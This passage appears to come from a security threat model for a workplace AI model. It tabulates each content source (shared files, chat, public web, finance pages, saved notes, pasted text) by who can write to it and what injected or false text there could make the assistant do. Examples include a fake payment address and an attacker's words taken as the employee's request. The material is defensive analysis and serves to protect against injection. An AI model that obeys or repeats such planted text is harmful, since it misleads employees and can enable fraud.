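| Shared files | Employee or guest who can share a file | Company login | Same as mailbox | Same as mailbox | False report; outside text copied into a colleague's file |
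| Workplace chat | Any member, even in an otherwise empty channel | Member's login, possibly stolen | Private messages and files fetched for the question | Same as mailbox | False statement under a real member's name |
| Public web | Anyone who can publish a page | None | The question and anything already in the context | Answer; open permitted addresses | False answer on a subject the company's files don't cover |
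| Finance department's pages | Finance staff | Login with editing rights | Same as mailbox | Answer with the department's authority | Mistake, or a false address copied in good faith |
| Saved notes | Anyone whose text the assistant read before saving | None | Notes about the employee | Whatever the original source allowed | Note treated as trusted if the software drops its label |
| Employee's request | Author of any text the employee pastes or a link fills in | Employee's login | Everything the assistant can fetch | Everything the employee allows the assistant to do | Stranger's words treated as the employee's |

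The limits on sending mail make theft harder in every row except the last, where the assistant takes the attacker's text as the employee's own request. They do little against the false address, because that attack only requires the assistant to answer. To guard against it, the company would still need a source filter on answers about payments, or a rule that employees phone the finance department before using a new address.

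The company would have to revise the table whenever it connected a new source, because the least-privileged writer can change. This may have happened when Slack AI began reading uploaded files.
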